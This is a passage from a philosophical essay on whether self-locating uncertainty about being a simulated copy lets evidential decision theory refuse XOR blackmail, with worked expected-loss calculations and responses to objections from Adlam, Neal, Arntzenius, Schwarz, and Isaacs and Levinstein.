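In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) questions the practice of assigning "pure" self-locating credences, which are credences about which of several subjectively identical observers in a single world one is. She argues that rationality does not favor any particular way of assigning them.

Part of Adlam's argument is practical. She considers five copies of a person, numbered 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, who spend a year in a coma and are fed in proportion to their numbers. When they wake, each bets on her own number without knowing which copy she is. If they want the largest total winnings across all the copies, they should all bet on 1. If they care about each copy in proportion to her body mass, they should all bet on 10. Adlam concludes that the credences behind such bets only express how much the bettor cares about each observer.

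Adlam also rejects the principle that one should divide credence equally among identical observers. Equal probabilities make sense for a fair die because of the physical process that produces the result, but no process assigns a person to an original body or a copy. She therefore thinks that someone who believes there are many simulations of herself may still be confident that she is not one of them. If the blackmail victim could be confident of this too, the reply would fail at its first step and she would face the original case again.

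Adlam's argument threatens the reply less than it seems to, because it concerns how to divide a world's probability among the observers in it. She allows that there may be a right way to assign probabilities to whole worlds, and she thinks that purely self-locating information should not change them. If the trading agent refuses, the 99.6% probability of a world without a scandal still all goes to its being the copy, and the agent can divide only the remaining 0.4% as it likes. Its credence in being the copy is therefore between 99.6% and 100%, and the expected losses under minimal SSA are exactly the same as before. Adlam's view is much harder to combine with SIA, under which the number of identical readers changes the probabilities of whole worlds. SIA led the homeowner to pay when her letter and the copy's were identical.

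## Objections and responses up to 2025

In notes to a 2025 podcast, Caspar Oesterheld listed Treutlein's post as "One way EDT can escape XOR blackmail". The escape works only if the victim has some reason to think she might be a copy, and Soares and Fallenstein do not mention a simulation.

### Prediction without a copy

A researcher can read source code without running it. If he finds that the program follows EDT, he can see that an expected loss of $100 million is less than one of $150 million and predict that the agent will pay, without any copy of the agent seeing the letter. An agent that is certain he works this way will pay, as in the original case.

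However, the agent does not have to be sure that there is a simulation. The following reconstruction, which uses minimal SSA, shows how high its credence must be. Let c be the agent's credence, before the letter arrives, that the researcher predicts by running one copy of it, and assume that c does not depend on whether there is a scandal. As before, q is the prior probability of scandal, B is the demand, L is the loss from the scandal, and the copy cares about the real agent's money.

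If the agent refuses, a world with a scandal always has a reader, because the real agent gets the letter. Such worlds keep their full weight, q. A world without a scandal has a reader only if there is a copy, so these worlds keep a weight of c(1 − q). If the agent pays, the worlds without a scandal keep their full weight and those with one are reduced to cq. The expected losses are:

Refusing: qL / [q + c(1 − q)]

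Paying: [cqL + (1 − q)B] / [1 − q + cq]

After some cancelling, refusing turns out to be better when

B/L > q(1 − c²) / [q + c(1 − q)]

The right-hand side is 1 when c is 0, which is the original result for EDT, and falls to 0 when c is 1, where the agent refuses any demand. At the original stakes, B/L is 2/3 and q is 0.004. The c² term is negligible here, so the condition is roughly 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.996c) < 2/3, which holds when c is above about 0.2%. Such a small suspicion is enough because a scandal, the other explanation for the letter, is itself very unlikely. At that value of c, the probability of a scandal given the letter and refusal is 2/3 instead of 1, so the expected loss from refusing is 2/3 of $150 million, or $100 million, which equals the cost of paying.

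If the scandal has a 50% probability, the right-hand side simplifies to 1 − c, so the agent refuses only if its credence in a simulation is above one third. With a 0.4% prior probability of termites, the homeowner with the termite letter refuses only if she is at least 88% confident that the predictor runs a copy of her.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) distinguishes two kinds of predictor. One sorts people into categories by ordinary observation and predicts from how others in each category chose. It needs no future technology and could be accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but it would not be close to perfect. Neal still thinks near-perfect prediction requires a simulation.

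This helps the trading agent, whose blackmailer has to be almost perfect. Neal writes mainly about human choosers, and a blackmailer might be able to predict a simple program by proof instead of simulation, but the agent needs only a 0.2% credence that it is being simulated. The distinction hurts the homeowner. Suppose the prior is still 0.4% and her predictor is wrong 40% of the time, about payers and refusers alike. If she receives the letter and there is no simulated copy of her, paying still has the lower expected loss, about $3,700 compared with $6,000 for refusing. A predictor who is right only 60% of the time could plausibly rely on the categories people fall into, without simulating her.

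If the agent knows which category she is in and how the predictor treats that category, the tickle defense works. She already knows what the predictor expected of her, so her choice gives her no further evidence about the termites. The problem remains when the predictor is rough and she does not know its methods.

The coin-toss model of Cooper and colleagues would help her. It treats a predictor who is right 60% of the time as simulating her with probability 20% and otherwise guessing at random. Somebody then reads the letter with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, whether or not there are termites and whatever she does. Under minimal SSA, the letter is therefore not evidence of termites, and she refuses. But if the predictor uses categories, this is only a model of how it predicts. She would also have to accept that she should identify with a prediction made without running a copy of her.

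### A copy with nothing to lose

The reply also assumes that the copy cares about the real agent's money. Suppose instead that each reader cares only about its own money and that the copy has none. The agent uses minimal SSA and divides the probability of each world equally among the letter's readers in that world. This calculation is again a reconstruction.

If the agent pays, it loses money through the demand only in a world without a scandal, where it has a half chance of being the real reader. If it refuses, it loses money only in a world with a scandal, again with a half chance of being real. The expected losses are:

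Paying: ½(1 − q)B

Refusing: ½qL

An agent following EDT therefore pays when q is greater than B/(B + L). At the original stakes, the threshold is 100/250, or 40%. The trading agent's prior is 0.4%, so it expects to lose $49.8 million by paying and $0.3 million by refusing, and it refuses. The homeowner's threshold is about 0.1%, so she pays at a prior of 0.4%.

The trading agent's refusal is a weaker defense of evidential decision theory than it first appears. Refusing makes the agent almost certain that it is the copy, which has nothing to lose. A selfish agent therefore refuses largely because refusing is evidence that the money at stake is somebody else's, which is an odd form of managing the news. The defense also assumes that the agent doesn't mind being a copy. If it would give up more than about $100 million not to be one, perhaps because the researcher deletes the copy afterwards,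 it pays. The agent might also reason that its choice matters to it only if it is real, and decide as if it were. It would then face the original case again and pay whatever the prior.

The better answer is that an agent programmed to fill a particular account shares that goal with its copy, though a human victim may not be able to give this answer.

Selfishness is a bigger problem when anthropic uncertainty is used to defend CDT than when it is used to defend EDT. In Newcomb's problem, a selfish chooser who takes both boxes gains $1,000 if she is real and loses nothing if she is the copy, so CDT recommends taking both boxes no matter how likely she thinks she is to be the copy. Anthropic uncertainty also doesn't help CDT in a prisoner's dilemma between near-identical twins if each knows which twin she is. EDT already recommends cooperation there, because each twin's choice is evidence about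 the other's.

### The honest letter

In Soares and Fallenstein's case, the researcher is honest and the agent has full knowledge of the situation. A critic could object that such an agent knows its letter is genuine, and that the anthropic defense replaces the case with an easier one in which some letters are false.

This objection is a reconstruction, but Neal anticipates a similar one about Newcomb's problem. One of his conditions is that the predictor fills the boxes before the chooser deliberates, so her thoughts cannot affect their contents. A simulated chooser breaks this condition, because her thoughts determine whether the predictor puts in the million. Neal accepts that simulation might seem to violate the terms of the problem, then works out what to do if one treats the scenario as legitimate.

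In the blackmail case, the letter given to the copy is a test input and can be false. The researcher cannot check it first, because whether it is true depends on the response he is trying to discover. He therefore cannot use this kind of simulation to predict the response and also guarantee that every letter anyone might read is true.

The researcher could avoid the falsehood by having the letter state only the rule by which he decides whether to write to the real agent. The letter would then be true for every reader, and the expected losses would be the same as before. The reply therefore requires no deception, only that reading the letter does not prove the researcher sent it.

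The critic might instead stipulate that the agent knows it is real. But an accurate copy would be equally certain that it was real, and it would be wrong. The real agent's certainty would therefore be unjustified, and a defender of EDT could blame the bad choice on that belief rather than on EDT. To keep the objection to EDT, the critic has to specify that the researcher predicts the agent's choice without copying the agent. This is a fair stipulation, and the agent then pays. The 2015 description does not specify how the researcher makes the prediction, so the reply works only for the version of the case in which the researcher uses a copy.

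### The Yankees and the Red Sox

Critics also accuse EDT of managing the news in cases that don't involve blackmail. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) imagines Mary, who repeatedly bets on baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. She is convinced that the Yankees win 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Just before each bet, a perfect predictor of her choices and of the games tells her whether she will win.

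If Mary hears that she will win, the Red Sox bet gains her $2 and the Yankees bet gains her $1. If she hears that she will lose, the Red Sox bet loses her $1 and the Yankees bet loses her $2. If she follows EDT, she bets on the Red Sox every time and loses an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = $0.70 per game. An agent who follows CDT and treats the result of the game as the fact beyond her control bets on the Yankees and gains an average of $0.70 per game.

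This case has a similar structure to the blackmail. Among people who hear the same announcement, those who bet on the Red Sox do better, just as payers do better among those who receive the letter. But Mary's betting affects which announcement she hears. Nine times in ten she hears that she will lose, while someone who always bets on the Yankees hears nine times in ten that she will win.

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, argue that the example is subtly incoherent. Their argument draws on the philosopher Michael Dummett's work on when someone can coherently believe that her acts affect the past. They also argue that Arntzenius averages the returns over the wrong population of acts.

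In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Wolfgang Schwarz discusses Ahmed's answer in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Ahmed holds that the relevant returns are those the agent can foresee from her evidence when she chooses. Once Mary has heard that she will win, she can foresee a larger gain from betting on the Red Sox. Schwarz replies that this amounts to judging a theory by whether it agrees with EDT. He would prefer to compare agents while holding fixed the facts outside their control, but admits that he has no neutral argument for this either. If he is right, neither defenders nor critics of EDT can use the statistics to settle the blackmail dispute.

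Mary's predictor also faces a difficulty that does not depend on the argument from Dummett. Suppose Mary decides to bet on the Yankees if she hears that she will win and on the Red Sox if she hears that she will lose. If the Red Sox are going to win the game, neither announcement can come true. The predictor can therefore be perfect only if Mary's responses always allow at least one of the announcements to come true. The blackmailer does not have this problem, because he can always stay silent.

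Treutlein's idea may extend to this example. Suppose the predictor learns how Mary bets by running two copies of her, one for each announcement. One copy then hears "you will win" whichever team is going to win, so under minimal SSA the announcement gives Mary no evidence about the game. If she expects to bet the same way after either announcement, and cares about the real Mary's winnings, EDT recommends betting on the Yankees. To rule out the possibility that the agent is a simulation, a test of EDT needs a case without a predictor.

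### Red lights and torture

Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case in which John's captors toss a fair coin in private. They will release him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. First he goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round a light flashes, and it is green with probability 90% after heads and red with probability 90% after tails. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the light so that any later flash is red too. His captors then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he always makes the same decision when he sees red.

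John now sees a red light. If he does not pay, his credence that he will be tortured is 90%. If he pays, two sequences of lights are possible. In one, both lights are red, and the second is no evidence because he rigged it, so the probability of torture is 90%. In the other, a green light comes before a red one, and the two cancel out, so the probability is 50%. Since John does not know which sequence he is in, his credence is between 50% and 90%. Paying is therefore better news, and if he dreads torture enough, EDT recommends it.

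The payment does not affect the coin and only makes red lights more common and so less alarming. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a company that predicts migraines to add some false alarms. Someone following EDT would not buy the false alarms in advance, since they do not prevent migraines. But on the day an alarm came, she would be glad to learn that she had bought them.

Uncertainty about which observer one is helps EDT in the blackmail case, but here John pays because he does not know which round he is in. If he knew it was the first, his credence in torture would be 90% whether he paid or not, and he would keep his dollar.

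Minimal SSA can still help John. Isaacs and Levinstein discuss the Relevance Limiting Thesis, whose most common form treats worlds as minimal SSA does. Under this rule, a red light rules out only the worlds in which John sees green twice. These worlds have a probability of 41% whether or not he pays, and his credence in torture is 0.495 / 0.59, or about 84%, either way, so paying gains him nothing.

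Most philosophers reject the thesis, and Isaacs and Levinstein illustrate why. Their example replaces each green flash with the sequence green, green, red, and each red flash with green, red, red. John is then certain to see both colors at some point, so the thesis implies that he learns nothing about the coin from the lights. Yet red lights are plainly more common after tails. The example counts against a rule that the homeowner needs in order to refuse when there is only one simulation.

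The thesis no longer protects John in a second version of the case, where another coin determines whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the reverse. He never has the same experience twice, so the major theories of self-locating belief all give the same answer. His credence in torture is 90% if he does not pay and about 87% if he does, so EDT again recommends paying. The colored paper played the same role in the homeowner's case.

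A defender might blame the memory loss, which some philosophers consider irrational in itself. Isaacs and Levinstein answer that twins who are sure to decide alike can replace John's two rounds. They accept that requiring ratification would plausibly change the verdict, but they are skeptical of such requirements because they sometimes forbid every available act. Payers also face torture exactly as often as non-payers. An agent following EDT could therefore refuse the blackmailer on anthropic grounds and still pay in John's cell to manage the news.

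### Attackers and their targets

Defenders of EDT can also concede that its followers pay the blackmailer but deny that this discredits the theory. Blackmail is an attack, and an attacker can single out the followers of any theory. Schwarz imagines a dinner at which supporters of CDT choose from an excellent menu, while supporters of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT supporters eat better, but this is no evidence for CDT. Real ransomware victims often pay too, and many think they are better off for it.

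The comparison fits the letter poorly. The dinner host punishes people for their theory, whatever they order, but the blackmailer responds only to how an agent would answer the letter, so an agent with any theory can avoid the demand by being disposed to refuse. Paying a ransomware demand may recover the files, and paying in Soares and Fallenstein's virus case stops the crash, but paying in response to the letter prevents nothing.
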